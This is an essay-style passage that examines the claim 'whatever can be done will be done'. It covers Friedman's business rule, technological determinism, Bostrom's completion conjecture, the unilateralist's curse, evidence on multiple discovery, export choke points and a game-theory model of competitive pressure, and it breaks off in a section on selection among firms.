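# Will Anything That Can Be Built Be Built? The "New Golden Rule of Business" and the Argument from Competition

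## Where the rule comes from and what it claims

Since the 1950s, engineers, philosophers and business writers have made versions of the claim that, in technology, "whatever can be done will be done". The business version adds that because someone is bound to build or use whatever technology makes possible, a firm or a worker can only choose between doing it and having it done to them. In 2006 the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman gave this version, "the rule" for short, its best-known wording. People have variously concluded from it that companies must innovate, that workers must retrain, that trade barriers are futile, and that nobody can stop a dangerous invention. Some of these conclusions could be right and others wrong, because the rule combines several claims, some much easier to defend than others.

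### Friedman's wording

Friedman announced "business rule No. 1" on 6 October 2006, in the New York Times column *Big Ideas and No Boundaries*: "Whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere." The only question left, he went on, is whether it happens "by you or to you". (The grander title "new golden rule of business" has no traceable first use.)

His subject that day was trade. The Doha round of world trade talks had stalled, and he expected the Democrats to win the House or the Senate and feared that they would block new agreements. As one example, he described a Silicon Valley founder who had outsourced marketing, sales support and patent filings to Indian firms. He used the rule to argue for openness, reasoning that if somebody will do the thing anyway, a country does best by being educated and flexible enough to do it first.

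The economist Dean Baker replied the same day in *Thomas Friedman Radically Ill Informed Protectionist*. He argued that if the United States really had free trade, newspapers could hire excellent reporters from India or Mexico at half the pay and put the New York Times out of business. Anyone could also copy and circulate Friedman's columns and books, which copyright law forbids. Baker wanted to show that Friedman was a protectionist, but his examples also bear on the rule, because both were technically easy and, on his account, held back by law.

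In the first edition of *The World Is Flat*, his book on globalization, Friedman (2005) gave a different Rule #1, which told companies under pressure to "dig inside yourself" instead of building walls. But the book already contains the reasoning behind the later rule, in his reply to critics who had accused him of technological determinism. "Guilty as charged," he replied. He believed that "capabilities create intentions": if people have the means to open an online shop with customers all over the world, they will open it, and if companies have the means to split up any job and send the pieces wherever someone does them best and cheapest, they will do that too. He drew a general lesson from economic history: "If you can do it, you must do it, otherwise your competitors will". He denied being a *historical* determinist, meaning that nothing guarantees people will use the new tools for anyone's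 benefit.

By the 2007 release of the book, Friedman had moved the rule to the top of his list and put a condition in front of it, "When the world is flat". In a flat world, as he uses the term, very many people are connected to each other, have cheap tools for inventing things, and have access to each other's markets and ideas. The book's version is therefore a claim about a particular period, which is easy to miss in the column's wording, "by someone, somewhere". He believes the rule because anyone who has an idea should expect somebody else to have a similar one and to pursue it "faster than you think".

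Friedman's evidence is a series of encounters. A driver in Budapest has a website in three languages, with music. A Peruvian who sells traditional ceramics online is looking into having them made in China. Friedman concedes that he "can't prove" the trend he sees in such stories. Even thousands of them would not prove the rule, because each describes something that somebody did. Counterexamples would be things that people could have done but did not, and he did not look for any. His examples also cover a limited range of cases, since they all recombine existing technology at low cost and none required a licence, a laboratory or a rare material.

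Friedman used the rule again eleven years later, in an interview for Deloitte's *Navigating the future of work* (2017). Cathy Engelbert, who then ran Deloitte's American business, cited an estimate that alternative arrangements such as gig and freelance work accounted for about 94 per cent of net new employment in the United States between 2005 and 2015. Asked whether the gig economy was here to stay, Friedman answered, "Well, it has to be," and quoted the rule. Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger, the economists who had produced the estimate, revisited it in 2019 and concluded that such work had probably grown only modestly.

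In the same interview he told a story about General Electric. In 2013 the company offered $20,000 in prizes and invited anyone in the world to lighten a part that fastens an aircraft engine to the wing. By Friedman's account to Deloitte, more than 600 entries arrived within six weeks, and the winner, a 21-year-old Indonesian who was not an aeronautical engineer, removed over 80 per cent of the weight. Friedman then gave the company's reasoning in the first person: if I do not tap outside talent, my competitors will, so I had better do it before somebody does it to me. The contest is decent evidence that skill is widely scattered and that a large firm can find it cheaply. The story does not show whether any rival was about to hold such a contest, or whether General Electric would have suffered without one.

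### Earlier versions

The first half of Friedman's sentence was already a saying among engineers. Andy Grove, who led the chipmaker Intel, called it a fundamental rule of technology in his management book *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996) and advised managers to prepare for these changes because nobody can stop them. When he retired in 2005, he proposed, apparently as a joke, his own counterpart to Moore's Law, which is named after his colleague Gordon Moore. "Technology will always win," he said, according to Techdirt's *Grove Retires, Makes Pitch For His Own Moore-Like Law* (2005); legal interference can delay a technology, but the technology will get around it. A reader of the site objected that plenty of technology has failed. Still, Grove was more careful than Friedman in one respect, because he allowed for delay, which may be all a regulator or a rival wants.

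Older authors mostly stated the idea to complain about it. In a 1954 book translated into English as *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul wrote about "technique", his term for all the efficient methods in every field, including machines. He thought the choice between methods had become automatic, because the most efficient one wins and whoever refuses it loses to those who accept it. He quoted the politician Jacques Soustelle as saying that the atomic bomb was necessary because it was possible, and took the remark as a motto for technical change in general.

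A year later the mathematician John von Neumann published "Can We Survive Technology?" in the magazine *Fortune*. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can ban one without the other, and that a ban on invention as such would go against the whole ethos of the industrial age. "For progress there is no cure," he concluded. But he also wrote that what could be done does not show what should be done, and he put his hope in case-by-case judgement.

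Later writers credit Dennis Gabor, the physicist who invented holography, with a "law" that people will make whatever they can make, but in *Inventing the Future* (1963) he urged people to choose among possible futures. Philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. In a 1967 paper, "The Triumph of Technology: 'Can' Implies 'Ought'", the systems theorist Hasan Ozbekhan accused planners of reversing this principle. He argued that they treated feasibility as a sufficient reason for going ahead, so nobody asked what a project was for.

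Ozbekhan criticises a value judgement, while Grove and Friedman make a forecast. In practice, the forecast protects the judgement from scrutiny. Someone who is sure that a thing will happen whatever they do has little motive to ask whether it should, and may help bring it about just because they are sure of it.

### Technological determinism and social shaping

Most of these statements rest on technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society adjusts to it. Its thesis about origins is that engineers follow an internal technical logic, in which one advance makes the next possible and politics and taste have little influence on the order. Its thesis about effects is that a new machine reshapes work, law and habits once it arrives. A person can consistently accept either thesis and reject the other. Milder determinists regard technology as the main force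 in social change but grant that circumstances affect how people take up a new device and how it changes their lives.

The opposing view, social shaping, took its name from a 1985 collection edited by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman. On this view, several designs would work at most points in a technology's history, and people with money, authority or custom to offer choose among them. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker worked through the standard example, the bicycle, in 1984. In the 1870s and 1880s, athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and a little dangerous, and many women and older riders avoided it for the same reason. Makers tried many alternatives. The air-filled tyre was meant to reduce vibration, which sporting cyclists did not consider a problem, and they accepted it only when riders using it started to win races. On this account, the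 modern bicycle resulted from a disagreement over what a bicycle was for, though its success will seem obvious to a historian who looks only at the winning design.

The historian David Nye has observed that most of his colleagues reject technological determinism, but that it remains influential in public life. The AI company Mechanize, for example, restated it in 2025. The historians' rejection weakens Friedman's argument less than one might expect. He called himself a determinist, but the mechanism he described is commercial. A business must do a thing because otherwise its competitors will, and without competitors it no longer has to. His rule is therefore a claim about social pressure, of the kind that the social shaping school studies. It also assumes that this pressure is nearly everywhere and nearly always favours doing the thing, and that assumption needs testing.

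Social shaping raises a difficulty about the word "whatever". If ten designs of a machine are workable and the market settles on one, people have built the machine but left nine workable designs unused. How often the rule is true therefore depends heavily on how broadly we describe the thing that can be done.

### Four claims in one sentence

Testing the rule requires fixed meanings for three words. A technology is *feasible* if people could achieve it with known science and affordable resources, whether or not it would be profitable. Its *development* is the first working version, made by anyone. Its *adoption* is regular use by many firms, states or people. The meaning of Friedman's "can be done" shifts between feasible and profitable. If "can" means "can at a profit", the rule is just the unsurprising claim that businesses tend to do what is profitable. If "can" excludes anything the law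 forbids or the public detests, the rule is true by definition, because every refusal counts as an impossibility. The rule could turn out to be false only if "can" means technically feasible.

With those meanings in place, the rule separates into four claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual development | Someone, somewhere, will at some time make a working version | No observation up to any given date |
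| Early development | Someone will do so soon after it becomes feasible | A feasible technology that nobody builds for decades |
| Forced adoption | Once it exists, competitors will have to use it | A working technology that most competitors leave alone |
| Displacement | Those who do not use it will lose their customers or their jobs | Holdouts who keep both |

Some of these claims can hold while others fail, as the history of one calculating machine shows. Between 1847 and 1849 the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine No. 2, a machine for computing and printing mathematical tables. The British government had already spent about £17,000 on an earlier engine that he never finished, and it declined to pay for this one. Nobody built it in his lifetime. The Science Museum in London completed the calculating section in 1991, working to a precision that Victorian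 workshops could have reached, and the machine worked. Eventual development therefore holds in this case, but early development fails by some 140 years. Forced adoption and displacement also fail, because no maker of calculators had to copy the engine in 1991 or lost sales by ignoring it.

A defender of the rule could fairly reply that somebody did soon build a difference engine. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son who had read about Babbage's earlier engine, completed a smaller one of their own in 1853. This supports the claim of early development only if we loosen the description so that "it" means any machine that computes tables by the method of differences, and it doesn't support the other two claims. Only two institutions bought machines of the Scheutz design, an observatory in Albany, New York, and the General Register Office in London, and makers of tables kept employing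 human calculators for decades.

None of this means that forced adoption and displacement are rare. The 2005 edition of *The World Is Flat* gives a good example of both. Ken Greer, a friend of Thomas Friedman's, ran a commercial photography firm in Minneapolis. When professional digital cameras became as good as film, his clients expected him to do the processing and retouching that outside laboratories had done, and they refused to pay extra. "The competitive marketplace and the technology forced us into it," he told Friedman. Within a single month his firm lost three jobs to solo freelancers. The equipment was affordable, and customers could judge the results themselves and easily change supplier. Greer's experience is a poor guide to markets where buyers cannot easily switch or newcomers cannot enter cheaply.

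"By you or to you" is a dilemma only if all four claims are true. Otherwise, nobody may do the thing for a long time, or somebody may do it with little effect on you. Both happened with Babbage's engine, which went unbuilt for a long time and had little effect once it was built.

### The technological completion conjecture

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, has given the most careful statement of the claim of eventual development. In "The Future of Humanity" (2009), and again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he proposed that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. He named this the technological completion conjecture.

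Bostrom's conjecture is worded differently from the rule in several ways. It is about capabilities, such as being able to travel to other planets, so it holds even if a world acquires a capability by one route and neglects a dozen others. The bicycle and Babbage are therefore not counterexamples to it. It is also restricted to important and basic capabilities, which excludes most of what a business means by a new idea. But "possible" is broader than "feasible", since it covers whatever physical law and available materials permit, including technologies that depend on science nobody has yet done.

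He also described two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while research in general continued.

That second possibility shows what the condition about ceasing is for. Extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization or a lasting worldwide halt to research would meet it, and the conjecture makes no prediction in those cases. A ban on one technology while other research continues would not meet it. So the conjecture implies that every such ban on an important capability eventually fails, or that people reach the same capability another way. This is a strong claim about the very long run, supported mostly by the argument that over centuries there will be many researchers, governments and motives, and one success is enough. A narrower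 reading of the condition would require work on the particular technology to continue. The conjecture would then be much safer but much less interesting, since it would amount to little more than the claim that people who keep looking will find whatever can be found.

Bostrom thinks people should try to influence how technology develops even if the conjecture is true. His principle of differential technological development recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the defence is ready before the threat. The principle makes sense only if people can influence when technologies arrive and in what order, and the conjecture fixes neither. Anyone who argues from "humanity will get there in the end" to "it makes no difference what we do now" is adding a premise about timing that Bostrom doesn't supply.

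### Why the date matters

Eventual development is the claim that for every feasible technology, there is some time at which someone develops it. Nobody can refute this by observation, because if a feasible technology has gone unbuilt for a century, a defender can always reply that its time has not come yet. Karl Popper made the general point about statements that something exists somewhere, without limits of place or time. A search can confirm such statements but can never rule them out. The record of an undated claim therefore looks better than it deserves, since each new invention counts as a success but an invention's failure to appear never counts as a failure of the claim. The closest Friedman comes to a deadline is "faster than you think", which depends on how soon the reader expected the technology.

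Moore, the colleague in Grove's joke, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for ten years, to about 65,000 in 1975. That forecast had a quantity and a date, so anyone could check it, and in 1975 Moore revised the pace to a doubling every two years. "Technology will always win" has neither, so no result could force anyone to revise it. Von Neumann's essay contains both kinds of statement. His claim that progress has no cure can't be tested, but he also expected deliberate intervention in the climate within a few decades, on a scale hard to imagine in 1955. Seventy years later no state attempts anything of the sort. He may still turn out to be right that it will happen, but he was wrong about the timing, which people making plans in 1955 needed to know.

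A testable version of the rule might be that within twenty years of a technology becoming feasible, someone has a working version, and within another twenty, most firms in the trade use it. The twenty-year periods are arbitrary, but the person making the claim has to fix in advance the description of the technology, the date it became feasible, the deadlines, and what share of firms counts as most. Babbage's second engine already shows that this version is false if it is meant to cover every technology. Whether it holds for a given proportion of technologies, say nine in ten, is an open empirical question, and a useful one for a firm that is deciding whether to wait and wants to know the odds over the next few years.

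Answering that question requires a sample of feasible technologies chosen without regard to whether they were built, which is hard to find. Museums and product catalogues contain things people built, and Friedman met people on his travels who had gone ahead and built something. Old patent files and engineering proposals would be better sources, because people wrote them before anyone knew whether the technology would be built.

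## Why one inventor's refusal seldom stops an invention

If many people are able to build a thing, only one of them has to succeed for it to exist, even if the others decline, fail or lose interest. One engineer's refusal therefore usually makes little difference. It can prevent the invention only if nobody else will build it without that engineer. This part of the case for the rule doesn't depend on competition, since it would hold even if nobody gained by being first or feared a rival.

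### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose each of n laboratories has a probability p of building a working version of some new technology in any given year. Over t years, they make nt attempts between them. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^(nt), so the probability that at least one laboratory succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^(nt).

If 20 laboratories each have a 2 per cent chance of success a year, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is about 98 per cent, even though each laboratory's own chance is only about 18 per cent. With three laboratories, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 45 per cent.

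Now suppose that one laboratory refuses on principle. If it is one of 20 laboratories, its refusal lowers the chance of success within ten years from 98.2 to 97.8 per cent and delays the technology by about seven weeks on average. If it is one of three, the chance drops from 45 to 33 per cent. The claim that "someone else will do it" therefore depends on how many others are capable of doing it, and people who make the claim seldom give that number.

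The formula also assumes that the laboratories succeed or fail independently, which is often wrong. All 20 may need the same material, rely on the same untested theory or be subject to the same law. If a shared barrier has a 30 per cent chance of stopping them all, the overall chance of success falls from 98 to about 69 per cent. Even a thousand laboratories could not raise it above 70 per cent.

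Ignorance about p has the same effect. Suppose experts put each laboratory's yearly chance of success at 2 per cent because they see even odds that the approach works, in which case the chance is 4 per cent, or doesn't, in which case it is zero. The probability that at least one laboratory succeeds within ten years is now only about 50 per cent. If one laboratory fails for the whole decade, it is probably because the approach doesn't work, and then all the others fail too.

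The formula also treats p as constant. If p stays above zero and doesn't shrink, success becomes practically certain as long as people keep trying, which is the intuition behind Bostrom's completion conjecture. But p can shrink, because people lose interest in problems. If the yearly chance in the 20-laboratory example halved every year, the probability that anyone ever succeeded would level off at about 53 per cent.

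### The unilateralist's curse

So far p has been the probability of technical success. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same arithmetic to disagreements about whether something is worth doing. In its model, each of N people or states can take some step alone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each separately estimates the step's value, with random errors that are equally likely to make the estimate too high or too low. If the step is harmful, each has some probability p of mistakenly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one makes this mistake and acts on it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

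The chance that someone wrongly goes ahead rises quickly with the number of decision-makers. If their errors follow a normal distribution and the harm is as large as one standard deviation of those errors, a single decision-maker goes ahead wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent with four decision-makers and about 97 per cent with 20. In one of the paper's imagined cases, 20 nations could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead. None of them is greedy or careless, and their estimates are right on average, but the outcome is bad because the most optimistic nation decides for everyone.

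*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, the winner's curse. The winner of an auction may well have paid too much, since every other potential bidder thought the item was worth less.

Bostrom and colleagues also give real examples. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. He reportedly said they could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he resolved to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, so his silence could hardly have kept the secret for long. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he thought the Germans were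 probably working on a bomb. He later left the Manhattan Project, believing he had overestimated that threat.

People who know they are in this position can correct for it. Each can ask what the step is probably worth if everyone else has judged it a mistake, and act only if it still looks good. In one version of the model, someone deciding alone needs only a positive estimate of the step's value, but two people do best if each acts only when the estimate exceeds 0.54, and members of a group of four should wait for an estimate of 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people wrongly take the curse to affect every group, however its members reason. That is fair, but in practice everyone who is able to act has to make the correction, because one person who ignores it can be enough for the step to be taken.

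A stronger objection concerns the advice that Bostrom and colleagues draw from the model, a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has usually done good, and notes that their own paper concedes that the historical record does not clearly support the principle. This objection does not change the arithmetic. If the true value of the step is as far above zero as it was below zero in the earlier example, at least one of four independent judges will almost certainly take it. Having many actors makes both useful and harmful inventions more likely, so one person's decision to go ahead is poor evidence that most informed people approved.

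### How often people make the same discovery

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell applied for a telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. The engineer and writer Brian Potter, in an article quoted by (Roughly) Daily (2025), describes such close races as common among famous inventions. If Bell had refused to work on the telephone, Americans would very probably have got one from Gray.

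The main evidence that inventors are replaceable in this way is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 cases in which this had happened at about the same time. They concluded that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions are in place, and that no particular inventor is essential. The sociologist Robert Merton (1961) went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*. He called independent multiples "the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one" and thought that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. He reasoned that scientists drop a project when they see the result in print, so many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by several if publication had come later. *The future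 of AI is already written* (2025), by Mechanize's founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, quotes Merton's "dominant pattern" passage in support of technological determinism.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. People who cite multiple discovery often forget the second condition, which corresponds to the n in the formula.

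In "The Myth of the Sole Inventor" (2012), the law professor Mark Lemley reviewed the histories of celebrated inventions and concluded that two or more teams had independently developed almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. He was criticizing patent law, which rewards the first inventor on the theory that the public would otherwise have gone without the invention.

None of these lists can show how common multiple discovery is. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that their compilers didn't try to survey all ideas, so the lists prove only that such coincidences happen. Ogburn and Thomas found 148 cases, but the total number of inventions they were drawn from is unknown. Their list could include only inventions that at least two people had made, and no list could include a feasible invention that nobody made. Historians also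 look hardest for forgotten rivals when an invention is important, so important inventions are more likely to be listed. Loose descriptions inflate the count too, as they did with Babbage's engine. Thomas Edison, Joseph Swan and Alexander Lodygin all invented "the light bulb", but not the same lamp.

Clancy therefore looked for studies that start from a whole population of projects, papers or patents:

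- In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists. While 63 per cent had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers, only 1.2 per cent said that it had already happened on their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through, that implies a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project.
- Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and deposit their finished models in a shared databank, usually in confidence, before they publish. The deposits from 1999 to 2017 reveal teams that were working on the same or closely related proteins without copying each other. They found this for 2.9 per cent of proteins.
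- Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, and when two applicants claimed the same invention the patent office held a proceeding to decide between them. It issued 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014. Even if every one was a true case of independent invention, that is about 0.02 per cent of the successful applications.

Michaël Bikard of the business school INSEAD searched for pairs of scientific papers that report the same discovery. He reasoned that if later authors repeatedly cite two papers together in one bracket, they probably think the papers make the same point. An algorithm found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of more than 29 million biomedical papers. The paired papers have similar wording and close publication dates, and they often appear next to each other in the same journal issue. They make up far less than one percent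 of the database, but this share is not an estimate of the true rate, because the method misses papers with few citations and pairs whose citing articles are not available in full. Bikard told INSEAD Knowledge that several teams can share credit for a scientific discovery but not for a technological invention. The patent figure is probably too low as well, since an inventor who has clearly lost the race has little reason to file.

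Clancy used the rates for papers to estimate what happens when a researcher abandons an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. On these figures, one researcher's refusal would quite often delay a discovery by decades.

That estimate is for an average idea, however, and most ideas are minor. More researchers work on promising problems. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance each year of being discovered by someone else, the probability that nobody else discovers it within 20 years is only 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that if one researcher doesn't make an important discovery, others are likely to, but that this is much less true of the details. He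 thinks the most vulnerable ideas are those whose importance nobody can see in advance, because few people are working on them.

His figures probably understate how many others could have made each discovery, since scientists avoid problems that they know others are about to solve and might have taken them up if no one else had been working on them. The pattern fits Friedman's rule fairly well where the prize is large and obvious, but it fits "whatever can be done" poorly, because most of what can be done offers neither a large prize nor an obvious one.

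### Price's apple-pickers

Merton thought frequent multiples showed that discoveries are nearly inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested another reading in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach up at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. By luck, some apples get two or three hands and others get none. Under the Poisson distribution, if possible discoveries have m discoverers on average, the share with exactly k discoverers is m^k × e^(−m) / k!. When m is one, as with the apples, 37 per cent of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37 per cent have one, and 26 per cent have two or more.

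Price compared the model with a set of 264 multiples that Merton had examined. The fit is close:

| Independent discoverers | Price's model, per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's multiples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Not observable |
| One | 368 | Not included |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

The model fits poorly only in the last row. The surplus there suggests that some discoveries attract far more searchers than average, as Hill and Stein's proteins did.

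The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton describes two later tests in *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers. In 1978 he found that Poisson distributions could explain almost all the variation in the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. In 1979 he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations: chance, individual genius, and the zeitgeist, the idea that the state of knowledge makes a discovery ripe. Chance was the best explanation, followed by the zeitgeist. He concluded that the probability of discovery is too low to prevent a large proportion of complete failures, so the course of science and technology is largely undetermined.

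So multiples are weaker evidence for inevitability than they seem. A moderate chance of success, spread over enough people, produces many multiples and still leaves much undiscovered. If discoveries were nearly certain, we would expect far more multiples than anyone has found. The example of 20 laboratories gives a mean of about four successes per possible discovery, at which people would make 91 per cent of possible discoveries more than once and only 7 per cent exactly once. A determinist can answer, with Merton, that publication cuts most duplicates short. That may be right, but it makes the case for inevitability depend on duplicates that never happened.

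The 37 per cent is also less certain than it looks. Nobody has counted the undiscovered apples, and Price extrapolated their number from the discoveries that people did make. Adding any number of possibilities that nobody ever looked for would not change Merton's list. Models built on different assumptions can match the list equally well and still give different estimates of how much goes undiscovered.

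If a second generation of 1,000 pickers reaches for the same apples, the mean rises to two pickers per apple and the share left untouched falls to about 14 per cent. After a third generation it is 5 per cent. Price's model is therefore compatible with the claim that people eventually develop whatever is feasible, but it counts against the claim that they do so early.

### Isolated civilizations

A better test of inevitability would be to run history several times without contact between the runs. The Americas come close to such a test, since their peoples had almost no contact with the rest of the world for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that when Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he would have recognised their irrigated fields, rectangular street grids, currency, tax officials and professional army. They infer that societies with similar problems develop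 much the same technologies, because there is often only one efficient solution.

Archaeologists have found that people domesticated plants separately in the Near East, China, Mesoamerica, the Andes and New Guinea, among other places. They all did so in the several thousand years after the last ice age, although people much like us had lived without farming for a very long time before that. The timing suggests that these groups were responding to a shared change, probably a warmer and steadier climate, and that farming was likely to appear somewhere once conditions were right.

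Writing was also invented independently more than once. It appeared in Mesopotamia before 3000 BCE, in China by about 1200 BCE and in Mesoamerica some centuries later. Egypt may be another case, but Egyptians could have got the idea from Mesopotamia. Some two thousand years separate the first two dates, so this is evidence only that others would eventually develop an invention, not that they would do so soon.

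Other technologies did not arise repeatedly. Nobody in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans came. The Incas governed millions of people without writing in the usual sense, keeping records on knotted cords instead. Nearly every alphabet in use descends from one script that speakers of a Semitic language devised almost four thousand years ago. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the independent inventions, but people in Mesoamerica put wheels on small clay animals and never built carts, at least partly because they had no draft animals.

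A list of civilizations also overstates the number of independent cases. Europe, Asia and North Africa exchanged goods and ideas for millennia, and Spain got its paper, gunpowder and zero from people further east. Comparing Spain with the Aztecs is therefore closer to two trials than to a dozen, and two trials are too few to distinguish a certain technology from a merely likely one. If each hemisphere independently had a 60 per cent chance of developing something by 1500, both would develop it 36 per cent of the time, and we would then count it as inevitable.

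More recent separations were shorter but left better records. Clancy describes work by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger on the First World War, which cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. The share of citations going to enemy papers fell by 85 per cent. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two sides also worked on increasingly different subjects throughout the war.

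The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for decades, and George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that their work had developed in different directions. Soviet researchers were far ahead in the fields that Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold had built up. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. Clancy notes that the Soviet work had no obviously dramatic effect on the quality of American mathematics, perhaps because the most important results had reached Americans earlier or because Americans had found them independently. That would fit his view that other people would make the big discoveries if the original discoverers didn't, but often wouldn't make the smaller ones.

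### Choke points

The many-actors argument assumes that each would-be developer can go ahead without the others' help. The argument reverses when a project needs everyone's cooperation, because one refusal can then stop it, as when a permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Someone who controls an input, supplier or authority that every would-be developer depends on has much the same power to stop an invention.

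The standard modern example is the equipment for making advanced computer chips. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They produce the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it depends on the German firm Zeiss for the mirrors. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has refused to let ASML ship them to China.

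Suppose the 20 laboratories in the first example all need chips that only such machines can make. If one laboratory refuses, the chance of success within ten years falls by less than half a percentage point, but it falls to zero if the maker of the machines refuses to supply any of the laboratories and they have no substitute.

Buyers who are denied a controlled input often have a substitute, though usually a worse one. In 2023 the Chinese company SMIC used older machines to make fairly advanced chips for a Huawei phone by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and wastes more chips. Buyers can also try to copy the controlled input. Barnett and colleagues note that Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad anyway. ASML's machines are much harder to copy because they contain more than 100,000 parts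 and depend on skills that engineers at many firms built up over decades. Even so, Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet light, though it had not yet produced working chips.

The formula for many actors also applies to the choke point. If three states are each trying to replace the supplier, and each has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in any year, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is about 79 per cent. The laboratories would then start work, several years late. How long a refusal holds depends on how many others could replace the refuser and how hard they try. Being cut off gives them a strong reason to try harder.

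## How competition pushes a firm to build

The number of people able to build a technology helps explain why somebody builds it, but not why a firm that dislikes it would. Friedman's explanation was that if the firm doesn't build it, a competitor will. This pressure can work in two ways. Managers may foresee what a rival could do to them and act first, or they may not foresee it, and competition gradually drives the firms that chose badly out of business.

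### Two firms that would rather not build

Suppose two firms share a market. Each could build a new product, but both would be better off if neither did than if both did, because the product is expensive to develop and would mostly move existing customers from one firm to the other. If neither builds it, each earns $10 million a year. If only one builds it, that firm earns $14 million and its rival earns $2 million. If both build it, neither gains customers, both pay for development, and each earns $6 million.

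| | The rival doesn't build | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You don't build | You earn 10, the rival 10 | You earn 2, the rival 14 |
| You build | You earn 14, the rival 2 | You earn 6, the rival 6 |

If the rival doesn't build, you earn 14 by building and 10 by abstaining. If the rival builds, you earn 6 by building and 2 by abstaining. Building earns you 4 more whatever the rival does, which makes it your dominant strategy. The rival reasons the same way, so both firms build and earn 6 each, although each could have earned 10 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

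Friedman's "otherwise your competitors will" describes only the second column, where the rival builds and a firm that abstains ends up with 2. But even a firm that was certain its rival would abstain, as in the first column, would be tempted to build, because it would get 14 instead of 10. So a manager who says that rivals leave no choice, as some AI developers do, may be right about the payoffs but leave out part of the motive.

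The result depends on several assumptions. A firm must gain a lot by building alone. If the lone builder earned only 9, a firm that trusted its rival to abstain would abstain too. A firm must also lose a lot if only its rival builds. If a firm without the product still earned 7, it would do better to abstain when its rival built, and only one of them would build. The firms must be unable to make an enforceable agreement, and no outsider can be prepared to penalise them for building, since any fine above 4 would make abstaining the better choice. Finally, the firms are assumed to decide only once, whereas real rivals often meet again.

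IBM was in roughly this position in the mid-1980s. The historian Richard Tedlow (2005) recounts in *The education of Andy Grove* that IBM, then Intel's biggest customer, had long insisted that Intel license its processor designs to other chipmakers, which kept supplies plentiful and prices low. In 1985 Intel refused to license its new 386 chip this way, and IBM at first left the chip out of its computers. Then its rival Compaq adopted the 386. Compaq's computers ran the same software as IBM's, so buyers who wanted the faster machine could easily switch. IBM changed its mind and made a deal to produce some of the chips in its own factories.

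Most claims of competitive pressure, including Friedman's about General Electric's design contest, come with less evidence than that. Without some idea of the four numbers in the table, nobody can tell whether a firm is trapped or has simply found an attractive opportunity.

### Selection among firms

An industry can also change without any manager making this calculation. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that managers cannot maximise profits because they cannot foresee the results of their choices. But only firms that make a profit survive, whatever their managers were thinking.

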